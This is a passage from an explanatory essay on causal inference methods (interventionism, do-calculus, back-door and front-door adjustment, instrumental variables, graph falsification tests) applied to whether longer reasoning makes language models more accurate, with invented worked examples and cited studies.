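*Brief Is Better* (2026) gives an example from function calling, where a model chooses a piece of software to run and supplies its inputs. Accuracy was highest with only 32 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning may have lowered accuracy by moving the formatting instruction further from the answer. Length causes this distance, so the distance breaks none of Woodward's conditions and is part of the total effect, but it has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. The experimenters therefore repeated the instruction just before the answer at every length. On 100 tasks, accuracy still peaked at 32 tokens, so the distance cannot be the whole explanation.

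A causal relationship also has a range of conditions under which it holds. Woodward calls a relationship *invariant* under the interventions that leave it intact. His example is an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may hold for modest changes in both, but it will fail if somebody drowns the plant or heats it to 1,000 °C. It still describes causes within the range where it holds. The statement "all the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but not under the obvious intervention of adding another kind of coin.

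Where the belief about reasoning length holds depends partly on the model. In *BeyondBench* (2025), which uses algorithmic problems, increasing the reasoning budget from minimal to high raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 52% to 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 88% with a higher budget. GPT-5 and o3 stayed at about 97% whatever the budget, but they had almost no room to improve. These models are now old, but the same problem will affect any test whose questions are too easy for the model.

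### Interventions that change too much

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes other things along with its target and so may affect the outcome by another route. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) probably describes one. Adding a few hundred tokens of text before a problem shortened one model's reasoning by 18%, and adding more shortened it by 50%. The extra text also lowered accuracy, mostly on medium and hard problems. The shorter reasoning may have caused this drop, but the text may also have distracted the model. To find out, researchers could keep the extra text and force the reasoning back to its original length. If accuracy stayed low, shorter reasoning would not be the main cause.

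A different problem arises when a variable can be set to the same value in more than one way. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give an invented example in which total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
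| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" has no single effect on risk. In one example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, which gives an overall risk of about 48%. Depending on the drug used, producing a medium total could cut that risk to 10% or raise it to 80%. Records would not help predict a drug's effect, because people who already have a medium total have an average risk of about 61%, which matches neither outcome.

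A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either. It would measure the effect of whichever drug the doctors used, but the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to report the whole range of effects or to say "can't tell". The ambiguity is harmless if every way of setting the variable has the same effect on the outcome. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching "medium" give a risk of 30%, so a single answer is correct.

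### Wholes that consist of parts

Beliefs about a network's internals are often about a concept made up of many activations. For example, a researcher may believe that a model's internal estimate of a problem's difficulty makes it reason for longer. An experimenter can change that estimate only by changing activations, for instance by activation patching, which copies activations from another run.

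Baumgartner argues that Woodward's conditions then rule out any intervention on the concept. An intervention must be independent of every cause of the output that is not on a path from the concept to the output. The activations are such a cause, since they influence the output and are not effects of the concept. But the concept cannot change unless the activations do, so no intervention on it is possible, and by Woodward's definition it causes nothing. The argument assumes that the concept is distinct from the activations. Baumgartner rejects the conclusion and takes it as a reason to give up either that assumption or the 2003 version of Woodward's theory.

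Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument is wrong to hold the parts of a whole fixed, because an intervention on the whole should change its parts to match. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that the parts are not confounders. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) calls such interventions fat-handed because one action alters the whole and its parts together, and concludes that neither causes the other.

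Woodward's reply is easier to accept, because if wholes could not be causes, reasoning length could not be one either, since nobody can lengthen a text without adding particular words. But Baumgartner has a further argument that is harder to answer. He says that if we relax the conditions to let the parts vary, no experiment can establish that the whole caused the outcome and not just its parts. An experimenter can still produce the same whole from different parts and see whether the outcome is the same, as with the two ways of reaching a medium cholesterol level.

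### Three ways to lengthen reasoning

For reasoning length, researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and the results depend on which words they add.

The purest way to test whether extra tokens help without reasoning is to add meaningless filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, with no written reasoning. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%, so extra tokens can help even if they contain no reasoning. But on a simpler addition task, accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled sequences than with orderly ones, and filler placed before the question gave no benefit. Both results count against the idea that only the number of tokens matters.

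Other kinds of filler can do harm. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, but more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt the performance of every model except one. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, in a multiplication test, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while the names of animals or fruits cut it to near zero. Some of this filler seems to have changed the task the model was performing as well as adding length, which would make it a fat-handed intervention on length.

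A second method adds more reasoning, or states the same reasoning at greater length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) first compared pairs of answers that a model had given to the same question with the same plan, where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In one model's raw records, length and accuracy correlated at −0.252. With the plan held fixed, the longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were right only half a percentage point less often. One family of DeepSeek models did about two percentage points better with longer answers. Wang and Reid did not set the length of the answers, so these comparisons are observational, although they control for the question and the plan.

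Wang and Reid also intervened by having models rewrite the same reasoning in a short and a long version. The long version typically raised accuracy by one to four points, although many of the individual results could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment with six models, they padded the short version with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A version of about the same length with fuller reasoning scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded one.

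Filler therefore helped a great deal in one set of experiments and very little in the other. The models that Brauer and colleagues tested wrote no reasoning, so the filler may have given them their only chance to compute intermediate steps. In Wang and Reid's experiment, the steps were already written out. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks and models also differed. An experimenter could test it by adding filler to the same questions with and without written steps.

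The third method, which Zhou and colleagues used, prolongs the reasoning with "Wait" and ends it with a cut-off. After the cut-off, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted a heading for the final answer and allowed only ten more tokens. Cutting a model off in the middle of a calculation is very different from letting it plan a short solution. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) compared the cut-off with a method that steers the model towards finishing in time, and gave examples of problems that only the steered model solved under the same token budget. The method's developers chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the effect of a token budget, like that of a cholesterol level, can depend on how it is reached.

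### A form for stating the belief

An expert can make a belief refutable by filling in six lines before anyone runs the experiment. In the running example, "longer reasoning makes a model more accurate" might become:

| Line | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Cause and contrast | 4,000 tokens of written reasoning, compared with 1,000 |
| Outcome measure | Share of final answers that match the answer key |
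| Population | One named version of a model, on competition mathematics questions that it gets right in 20% to 80% of trial runs |
| Intervention | Block every attempt to stop before the target length, cut the reasoning off at the target, and ask for the answer in the same words at both lengths |
| Expected sign and size | A rise of at least 5 percentage points |
| Result that would refute it | Actual lengths are on target, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies wholly below 5 points |

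The population leaves out very easy and very hard questions because they would dilute any effect. *To Think or Not to Think* found little connection between length and accuracy on such questions. The trial runs should be separate from the experiment, so that lucky answers don't influence both. Asking for the answer in the same words at both lengths prevents the wording of the request from creating a difference.

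The fifth line should state the size of the predicted rise as well as its direction, because no finite experiment can rule out a rise of a hundredth of a point. The expert should choose the smallest rise that would matter to someone's decision. If the interval for the rise includes five points, the result is inconclusive. The experiment has not tested the belief at all if the actual lengths miss their targets.

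The last line is achievable only with enough questions. If accuracy is near 50% and answers are independent, asking 60 questions once at each length would give a margin of error of about 18 points on the difference, so even an observed difference of zero would not rule out a rise of five points. With 4,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.2 points. Using the same questions at both lengths usually narrows the margin further.

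*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning under 256 tokens led to the right answer more than 80% of the time, while reasoning over 1,024 tokens did so less than 30% of the time. Even a gap that large would not refute the belief, because no one intervened to set the length of the reasoning.

The expert may object that preventing the model from stopping makes it ramble, and that a better way of adding length would have worked. They can fill in a second form for that method, such as rewriting the reasoning in more detail, but they must do so before seeing its results. If one method raises accuracy by five points and the other doesn't, it is false that length helps no matter how it is added, and the expert can keep only a narrower belief about the method that worked.

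## Deriving predictions from the graph with the do-calculus

When nobody can run the experiment that would test a causal belief, an analyst can sometimes calculate its result from records and a causal graph. The do-calculus has three rules for doing this. The analyst starts with an expression that contains an intervention, such as P(Y | do(L = 4000)), and uses the rules to rewrite it until it contains only quantities that can be estimated from the records.

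If the rewriting succeeds, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the records determine a single value for it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as identifiable if any two structural causal models that share the graph and produce the same records also give the same value for the effect, however much their functions differ.

### Reading independences from a graph

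All three rules rely on d-separation, a test for whether a graph makes two variables independent, so that learning one tells us nothing about the other. The test looks at every path between them, where a path may run along arrows in either direction. Each variable in the middle of a path sits in one of three patterns:

- In a chain, D → L → C, harder questions (D) get longer reasoning (L), which costs more (C). Difficulty and cost are correlated. Among answers of the same length, they no longer are.
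- In a fork, L ← D → Y, difficulty affects both length and accuracy (Y) and so makes them correlated. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty removes that correlation.
- In a collider, T → L ← D, a token limit set by the user (T) and the difficulty of the question both affect length. The limit and the difficulty are unrelated, but they become correlated among answers of the same length. If an answer is short despite a generous limit, the question was probably easy.

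Colliders are the hardest to get used to. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates them with two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, but once we learn that at least one coin landed tails, the first has a two-thirds chance of being tails. If we then learn that the second landed heads, the first must be tails.

"Holding a variable fixed" means comparing only cases in which it has the same value. Holding fixed the middle variable of a chain or fork on a path blocks that path. A collider blocks the path unless we hold fixed the collider or one of its effects. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent, if every path between them is blocked.

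Adding the token limit and the cost to the running example gives a graph with five arrows: T → L, D → L, D → Y, L → Y and L → C. Five pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and the graph implies an independence for each of these pairs.

| Pair | Independent when we hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Limit and difficulty | Nothing |
| Limit and accuracy | Length and difficulty |
| Cost and limit | Length |
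| Cost and difficulty | Length |
| Cost and accuracy | Length |

Conditioning on length alone does not separate the limit from accuracy. It blocks T → L → Y but opens T → L ← D → Y, where length is a collider, so we must also condition on difficulty to block the second path.

### The three rules

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) introduced the rules. In each rule, X stands for variables we have already set, W for variables we have observed, and Y for the outcome. Z is the variable that the rule lets us add, remove or change. Either X or W can be empty. Each rule applies if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we delete certain arrows from the graph.

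Rule 1 adds or removes an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

We delete the arrows into X because an intervention cuts X off from its usual causes. We can ignore Z if knowing it would not help us predict Y once we have set X and observed W. For example, if an experimenter sets the length of the reasoning, knowing the cost of the answer does not help us predict whether the answer is right.

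Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

We delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. The only paths left between Z and Y are back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into Z. If X and W block all of them, setting Z to a value gives the same prediction for Y as observing that value. Nothing in the graph causes the token limit, so it has no back-door paths, and accuracy under an imposed limit equals accuracy among the recorded answers with that limit.

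Rule 3 adds or removes an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

We delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. If no open path then connects Z to Y, setting Z makes no difference to Y. For instance, making the reasoning longer doesn't make the question harder.

Rule 3 has an exception. We keep the arrows into any variable in Z that is still a direct or indirect cause of something in W after we have deleted the arrows into X. An expensive answer probably came from a hard question if the model chose the length, but not if an experimenter did. Setting the length therefore changes what we can infer about difficulty from the cost, even though it doesn't change the difficulty.

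The rules hold for any functions in the structural causal model. Their conditions cannot be loosened, because *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) includes a lemma that if a condition fails, its equation fails in at least one model with that graph.

### Back-door adjustment

In the triangle of difficulty, length and accuracy, three lines are enough to remove the do-operator and reach the formula given earlier:

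P(y | do(l)) = Σ_d P(y | do(l), d) P(d | do(l))

= Σ_d P(y | do(l), d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(y | l, d) P(d)

The first line uses ordinary probability to split the questions by difficulty and average over the groups. The second uses rule 3. After we delete the arrow into length, the only path between length and difficulty is L → Y ← D, and the collider Y blocks it. The third line uses rule 2. After we delete the arrow out of length, the only path between length and accuracy is L ← D → Y, and difficulty blocks it. Machine learning papers often repeat this derivation, sometimes with the rules numbered differently, as in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (2022).

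The following counts are invented. They describe 200 recorded answers, half of them to easy problems.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard problems | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All problems | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

The raw comparison puts long reasoning 19 points behind. The last line of the derivation weights easy and hard problems equally, because each makes up half of the records:

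Short: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Long: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

After adjustment, long reasoning is 12.5 points ahead. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which significance tests don't detect. The raw gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it would be significant at the usual 95% level despite having the wrong sign. The adjusted gap has about the same margin and just misses significance. Identification assumes unlimited data, as Pearl notes, so the analyst still has to estimate the answer's precision separately.

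Adjustment doesn't always reverse the sign, and it didn't when Feng and colleagues held difficulty fixed.

The general condition for this method is the back-door criterion, under which a set of variables is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path from the cause to the outcome and contains no effects of the cause. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers who define effects by potential outcomes make a similar assumption, called ignorability. Often several sets are sufficient, and the analyst can choose the easiest to measure. Suppose a router chooses a model using only a difficulty score. The back-door path is model ← score ← difficulty → accuracy, so the analyst can adjust for the logged score without measuring difficulty itself. But if the router sends every request with a high score to the same model, the logs contain no comparison for those requests, and the formula can't be applied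 to them.

Adjusting for only some of the necessary variables can replace one misleading comparison with another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how often an error in a model's written reasoning carried through to the answer. The rate was 33.5% for errors early in the reasoning, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% late. Late errors might do less harm because fewer steps follow them, which can be checked by holding the number of remaining steps fixed. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle errors and 30.6% for late errors. Late errors now look worst, probably because the late cases in this group came disproportionately from harder tasks, especially the BBH benchmark, where the rate was 38.1%. A proper comparison would also hold difficulty fixed, but the sample was too small for that.

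### What not to adjust for

Adjusting for everything in the records would be a mistake, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. Suppose, in another invented example, that longer reasoning helps only by giving the model room to check its work. The model checks 70% of its long answers and 20% of its short ones. Checked answers are right 80% of the time and unchecked ones 50%. If a coin toss decides the length, accuracy is 71% for long answers and 56% for short ones, so the effect is 15 points. But long and short answers are equally accurate within the checked group and within the unchecked group, so adjusting for checking would give an effect of zero.

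*DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, shows the same mistake in simulated data. The true effect was 10, but adjusting for the mediator gave an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and nothing in the data would have alerted the analyst.

Adjusting for a collider can make one variable appear to affect another when it does not. Suppose that answer length has no effect on accuracy, and that 60 of 100 short answers and 60 of 100 long answers are right. Users report half of the wrong answers in each group. They also report 10% of the right short answers and 40% of the right long ones, because long answers annoy them. Reporting is therefore a collider, since both length and accuracy affect it. The reported answers include 6 right and 20 wrong short ones, and 24 right and 20 wrong long ones. An engineer who studies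 only the reports will find that short answers are right 23% of the time and long ones 55%. Using all 200 answers and adjusting for whether a user reported them still makes long answers appear about five percentage points more accurate.

Some variables that occur before the cause are colliders too, so leaving out everything that happens after the cause does not completely solve the problem. Pearl warns against the common practice of adjusting for as many earlier variables as possible.

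### Front-door adjustment

Sometimes the confounder is missing from the records, but a mediator is there. Pearl's example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with a hidden gene that might cause both the craving for nicotine and the cancer. Front-door adjustment uses the tar to estimate the effect of smoking without measuring the gene. It needs three assumptions:

1. The cause affects the outcome only through the mediator.
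2. No open back-door path connects the cause and the mediator.
3. The cause blocks every back-door path between the mediator and the outcome.

The method estimates the two halves of the effect separately and then joins them. By rule 2, the effect of the cause (X) on the mediator (M) is simply P(m | x). The effect of the mediator on the outcome comes from back-door adjustment for the cause. To join them, rule 2 turns the observed mediator into one that somebody has set, and rule 3 then removes do(x), since the cause has no other route to the outcome. The result is

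P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all values of the cause, whichever value we are asking about.

In an invented example, a chatbot has a "careful" mode that makes a second pass over the answer more likely. The second pass happens for 80% of requests with the mode on and 20% with it off. Apart from the mode, it depends only on how busy the servers are. Users turn the mode on for half of all requests, mostly the hard ones, and the logs don't record how hard a request is.

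| | No second pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mode off | 80% right | 90% right |
| Mode on | 40% right | 60% right |

In the raw logs, accuracy is 56% with the mode on and 82% with it off. We find the effect of the second pass by averaging over the two rows, which gives 75% accuracy with it and 60% without it. Turning the mode on for everybody would give 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%, and turning it off would give 63%. The mode therefore raises accuracy by nine percentage points, even though accuracy in the raw logs is 26 points lower with it on.

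The assumptions are hard to meet. If the mode also changed the prompt, it would affect accuracy by a second route, violating the first assumption. If the servers were busiest when users asked the hardest questions, server load would violate the third.

Researchers have applied the method to language models by treating the written reasoning as the mediator between the prompt and the answer. *Causal Prompting* (2024) takes this approach and explicitly ignores any confounding of the reasoning itself to keep the graph simple. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) relax this simplification by also adjusting for observed confounders, such as external knowledge.

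All three still assume that the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. That is doubtful, because *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that models bypassed their written reasoning in 37% to 54% of cases, depending on the position in the reasoning. The method also seems unnecessary for estimating a prompt's average effect, since anyone who can send prompts can randomize them.

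### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation in the cause that is unrelated to the confounders. It has to affect the cause, have no effect on the outcome except through the cause, and share no common cause with the outcome. The token limit in the five-arrow graph meets these conditions even if nobody has measured difficulty.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a prompt asks for long or short reasoning, and the model follows the request only loosely. Average length is 1,500 tokens in one group and 1,000 in the other, and accuracy is 62% and 60%. If each extra token has the same effect, 500 tokens add two points, so 1,000 tokens would add four. The general formula for a linear model is

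effect of X on Y = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

where Z is the instrument and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables move together.

As Pearl explains, an instrument does not identify the effect without some restriction on the functions, such as the linearity assumed here. Accuracy also tends to level off as reasoning gets longer, so the estimate of four points per 1,000 tokens applies, at best, to the range of lengths that the coin toss produced. A weak instrument would be worse, because if the coin toss changed the average length by only 20 tokens, a chance difference of one point in accuracy would look like an effect of 50 points per 1,000 tokens. A request that also made the model more careful would not be an instrument.

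*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) applies the idea to image classifiers, which small changes to an image can fool. It attributes this weakness to hidden confounders of the image and the label, and uses an instrument that affects the image but is independent of the confounders. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, replaced the linear formula with two neural networks. The first predicts a distribution over treatments, and the second predicts the outcome, averaging over that distribution.

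Finding a good instrument is usually harder than using one. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses teams of language models to propose and criticise candidates, but whether a candidate affects the outcome by another route is still an empirical question. Companies that assign settings at random already have instruments, and a driving study in the next section also uses an instrument.

### When the rules cannot remove the do-operator

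In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta (2012) prove that they are in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. They first published the result in 2006, when Ilya Shpitser and Pearl also proved it. If an effect is identifiable from the graph and records of all its observed variables, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability will remove the do-operator. If no sequence does, the graph and the records do not determine the effect, and no statistical method can change that. Algorithms can decide whether an effect is identifiable and produce the formula if it is, so nobody has to search for the sequence by hand.

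The simplest failure is a graph in which L → Y and a hidden variable affects both L and Y. Suppose that in the records every answer with long reasoning is right, every answer with short reasoning is wrong, and there are equally many of each. In one model that fits these records, a coin toss decides the length, and the length decides whether the answer is right. In another, the coin toss decides both, and length has no effect. The two models produce identical records, but forcing long reasoning would give 100% accuracy in the first and 50% in the second.

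The completeness result does not extend to every case in which different teams keep different logs. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, consider a graph in which X → W, Z → T, and a hidden variable affects X and Z. One dataset records X with Z, another X with T, and a third Z with W. No dataset records W with T, but Kivva et al. prove that the three together determine how often each pair of values of W and T occurs. No sequence of the do-calculus rules derives these frequencies from the three datasets.

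Their example with two-valued variables shows why. Let c be the strength of the link between X and Z, a that of X → W, and b that of Z → T. The datasets supply c, ca and cb, and the answer depends on cab. Multiplying ca by cb and dividing by c gives cab, unless c is zero. Then the division fails, even though cab must also be zero. The rules can produce only a single formula made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and no such formula covers every case. So when the datasets are patchy, the rules' failure does not prove that the effect cannot be computed from them.

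When an effect is unidentifiable, an experiment is the best remedy. It may be enough to randomise a substitute that is easier to control than the cause itself, such as patients' diet instead of their cholesterol. The substitute must affect the outcome only through the cause, and the effect of the cause must be identifiable once the substitute is randomised.

Another option is to assume more, for example that the effect is linear or that some arrow is missing. Adding an arrow can make an effect unidentifiable but, unless we also restrict the functions, can never make it identifiable. Cautious experts who draw every arrow they can't rule out may therefore find that their graph supports no conclusion. They can fix this by finding evidence against particular arrows, since deleting one for convenience only hides the problem.

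### Bounds and hidden confounders

An analyst who can neither experiment nor defend stronger assumptions can still report the range of effects consistent with the records. For example, the analyst might have the same 200 invented answers but no record of their difficulty. Of the 100 long answers, 59 were right. If the other 100 had also been long, anywhere from none to all of them might have been right, so accuracy under long reasoning is between 29.5% and 79.5%. By the same argument, accuracy under short reasoning is between 39% and 89%. The effect of long reasoning is therefore between −59.5 and +40.5 percentage points.

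A range calculated in this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero. An instrument can make it much narrower. If a coin toss decides which length to request, and 90% of answers in each group have the requested length, we lack the relevant outcome for only 10% of each group. The range is then at most 20 points wide, without assuming linearity.

Sensitivity analysis starts from the opposite end and asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. Among the hard problems in the invented data, accuracy was 30% with short reasoning and 50% with long. Suppose length has no effect, but some hard problems are of a familiar type that the model gets right 62% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest. To produce the recorded figures, familiar problems would have to make up 20% of the short answers and 70% of the long ones. In general, when the hidden factor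 adds the same amount to accuracy at both lengths,

false effect = difference in accuracy × difference in frequency

which here is 40 points × 0.5 = 20 points. A factor worth 25 points would need a difference in frequency of 0.8.

Someone who knows the system can then judge whether such a factor is plausible. This one seems unlikely, because models would have to reason longer on easier problems, and they usually reason longer on harder ones. Hidden differences in difficulty would more probably make long reasoning look worse than it is.

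The DoWhy library automates a version of this check by adding a simulated common cause to the data and recalculating the effect. It can also replace the real cause with random numbers, which should reduce the estimated effect to about zero. Sharma and colleagues stress that an analysis can pass such tests and still be wrong.

### The same counts under two graphs

The do-calculus takes the graph as given, and reversing one arrow can reverse its prediction. For example, the labels "easy" and "hard" in the table of 200 answers could be replaced with "few wrong turns" and "many wrong turns", with every count unchanged. If wrong turns affect the length of the reasoning, they are a confounder, so the analyst should adjust for them and would find that long reasoning raises accuracy by 12.5 points. If length affects wrong turns, they are a mediator, so the analyst should not adjust for them and would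 find that long reasoning lowers accuracy by 19 points.

As with the original triangle, no records of the three variables could contradict either graph, and the do-calculus correctly derives each result from its graph. Collecting a million more answers would shrink the margin of error around both numbers but wouldn't show which is right. An analyst who doesn't know which way the arrow runs should therefore report both results, since reporting only +12.5 with a narrow interval would hide that the true effect may be −19. Records can contradict graphs with missing arrows, and the next section uses this to test them.

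## Testing the graph on recorded data

Recorded data can contradict the independences that a graph's missing arrows imply. Take the five-variable graph of token limit, difficulty, length, accuracy and cost. Among answers of equal length to equally difficult questions, those with a generous limit should be right as often as those with a strict one. If they are right more often, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause. The user might be such a cause, if people who set generous limits also write clearer prompts.

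### Why a count of violations misleads

One way to score a graph is to test every independence it implies and count the failures. Software can automate this, but the count is hard to interpret, as Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues explain in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023). A correct graph would fail about 5% of its tests if each test had a 5% false alarm rate, but no general-purpose independence test has its stated rate on every kind of data, and the actual rate also depends on how many variables the test holds fixed. In some of the paper's simulations, the true graph failed up to 20% of its tests, even after standard corrections for running many tests at once.

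The count also depends on the amount of data. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.1, a standard test will detect it about 17% of the time with 100 records and 89% of the time with 1,000. The same wrong graph can therefore look nearly perfect on a small log and poor on a large one. Each added arrow also makes a graph less likely to fail, and a graph that connects every pair of variables, like the triangle of difficulty, length and accuracy, cannot fail at all.

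### Comparing the graph with shuffled copies of itself

To find out whether a number of violations is high or low, Eulig and colleagues compare the graph with copies in which the variables have swapped places:

1. For each variable, list the others that are neither its direct causes nor its direct or indirect effects. If the graph is right, the variable is independent of each of them once we hold its direct causes fixed.
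2. Test these independences on the records and count the violations.
3. Leave the arrows where they are and shuffle the names of the variables, so that cost might take the place of difficulty.
4. Count the violations for the shuffled graph on the same records.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, perhaps 1,000 times, and work out how often a shuffled graph has no more violations than the original.

Shuffling doesn't change the number of independences or how many variables each test holds fixed, so the tests should give wrong results about as often for the copies as for the original.

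The share in step 5 is a p-value. The five-variable graph gives seven tests, and its variables have 120 possible orderings. Suppose the graph violates two of the seven independences, and only three of the 120 orderings, including the original, violate two or fewer. The p-value is then 3/120, or 2.5%, so at the usual 5% level the graph fits better than a random one.

A separate p-value, which can be calculated without any records, measures whether the graph could have failed the test. It is the share of shuffled graphs that imply exactly the same independences as the original. Those graphs always tie with the original, so if there are many of them, even the true graph can't do better than most shuffled graphs. For the five-variable graph, only the original ordering implies the same independences, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%. For a chain of three variables, two of the six orderings do,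 or 33%, and for the triangle, all six do.

Eulig and colleagues treat a graph as falsifiable by this method if the second p-value is at most 5%. They count such a graph as falsified if the first p-value is above 5%. If both are at most 5%, the graph has survived the test, which does not prove it right. Contrary to the usual reading of a p-value, a large first p-value counts against the graph. A correct graph could fail because the log is small, although in their simulations the average p-value for correct graphs exceeded 5% only with ten variables and ten records.

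They also applied the test to three sets of real data with graphs that experts broadly accept or that follow from a system's design.

| | Proteins in immune cells | Car models | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 11 | 6 | 39 |
| Arrows | 19 | 9 | 40 |
| Records | 853 | 398 | 432 |
| Implied independences violated | 8% | 50% | 22% |
| Shuffled graphs that did at least as well | 3.1% | about 0% | about 0% |

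The cloud graph came from a map of which service calls which. If one service waits for a reply from another, a delay in the second slows the first, so the arrows run opposite to the calls.

All three graphs did better than their shuffled copies, but all three would fail a rule that allowed a violation rate of at most 5%. The permutation test is less strict, and perhaps too lenient for the car graph. Some of that graph's violations may be false alarms, but an analyst who used it to decide what to adjust for would be relying on independences, half of which the data contradict.

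To see whether the test catches wrong graphs, Eulig and colleagues simulated two kinds of experts. One knew every arrow among some of the variables and guessed the rest. The other gave the true graph with some arrows added, removed or reversed at random. On the real data, the test on average rejected graphs from experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables or fewer, and graphs with at least half as many errors as there were true arrows. Real experts' mistakes might be harder to catch because they are less random. For example, a whole team might leave out the same common cause and still place most of the arrows well enough to do better than a shuffled graph.

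Doing better than a random graph is a weak standard. Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem so, but reply that many graphs fail to meet it, including those that two of three automatic discovery methods produced from the protein data. They also warn that an independence is no evidence for a graph if a discovery method used it to build that graph. The same applies if an expert studied the logs before drawing the arrows.

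### Checking the graph against effects already known

Experts often know the size of some effects before they study the target effect. Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023), in *Quantitative probing*, use these known effects, called probes, to check a model. The expert writes down each probe with a tolerance. The analyst builds a model that can predict both the probes and the target effect, and trusts its estimate of the target effect only if its predictions for the probes fall within the tolerances.

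In their example, the target is the effect of a garden sprinkler on whether the lawn is slippery. The expert expects the sprinkler to make the lawn wetter and wetness to make it more slippery. With the correct graph, the model estimated these two effects at 0.62 and 0.81, and the target at 0.52. When they reversed several arrows in the graph, the estimates for the target and for the sprinkler's effect on wetness both came out as zero. The zero effect on wetness contradicted the expert's expectation, which exposed the mistake.

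Probing could show whether length causes wrong turns or wrong turns cause length, which can't be determined from records of length, wrong turns and accuracy. In the 200 invented answers, 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones contain many wrong turns. If length causes wrong turns and nothing confounds the two, forcing long reasoning instead of short should raise the share of answers with many wrong turns by 60 percentage points. If wrong turns cause length, forcing the length should not change that share. A small experiment that counted wrong turns at two forced lengths would show which graph to use, without anyone checking whether the answers were right.

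Grünbaum and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with seven variables, using 24 probes for each. They started 2,200 runs, but 814 stopped because of modelling problems that needed manual attention. In the other 1,386, the more probes a model got right, the smaller its average error on the target. But 15 models got every probe right and still missed the target by at least 0.2. In one of them, the two target variables were not connected to the rest of the graph, so the probes could not reveal that the arrow between them pointed the wrong way. Only four of these 15 failures remained after the researchers excluded disconnected graphs.

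In another run, the model estimated a probe's effect as zero when the true effect was 0.07, which counted as correct because the tolerance was 0.1. Most models also got at least 80% of their probes right, probably because many of the true effects were zero and a wrong graph could easily reproduce them. The best probes are therefore effects of a known, nonzero size close to the target in the graph, each with its own tolerance. An analyst who repairs the graph because of a failed probe can't use that probe to test the repaired version, so it helps to keep some probes in reserve.

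### Testing a graph with one unusual event

A single outage or bug can also be enough to reject a graph. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) starts from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Its null hypothesis is that the graph is true, a much more demanding standard than fitting the data better than a shuffled copy.

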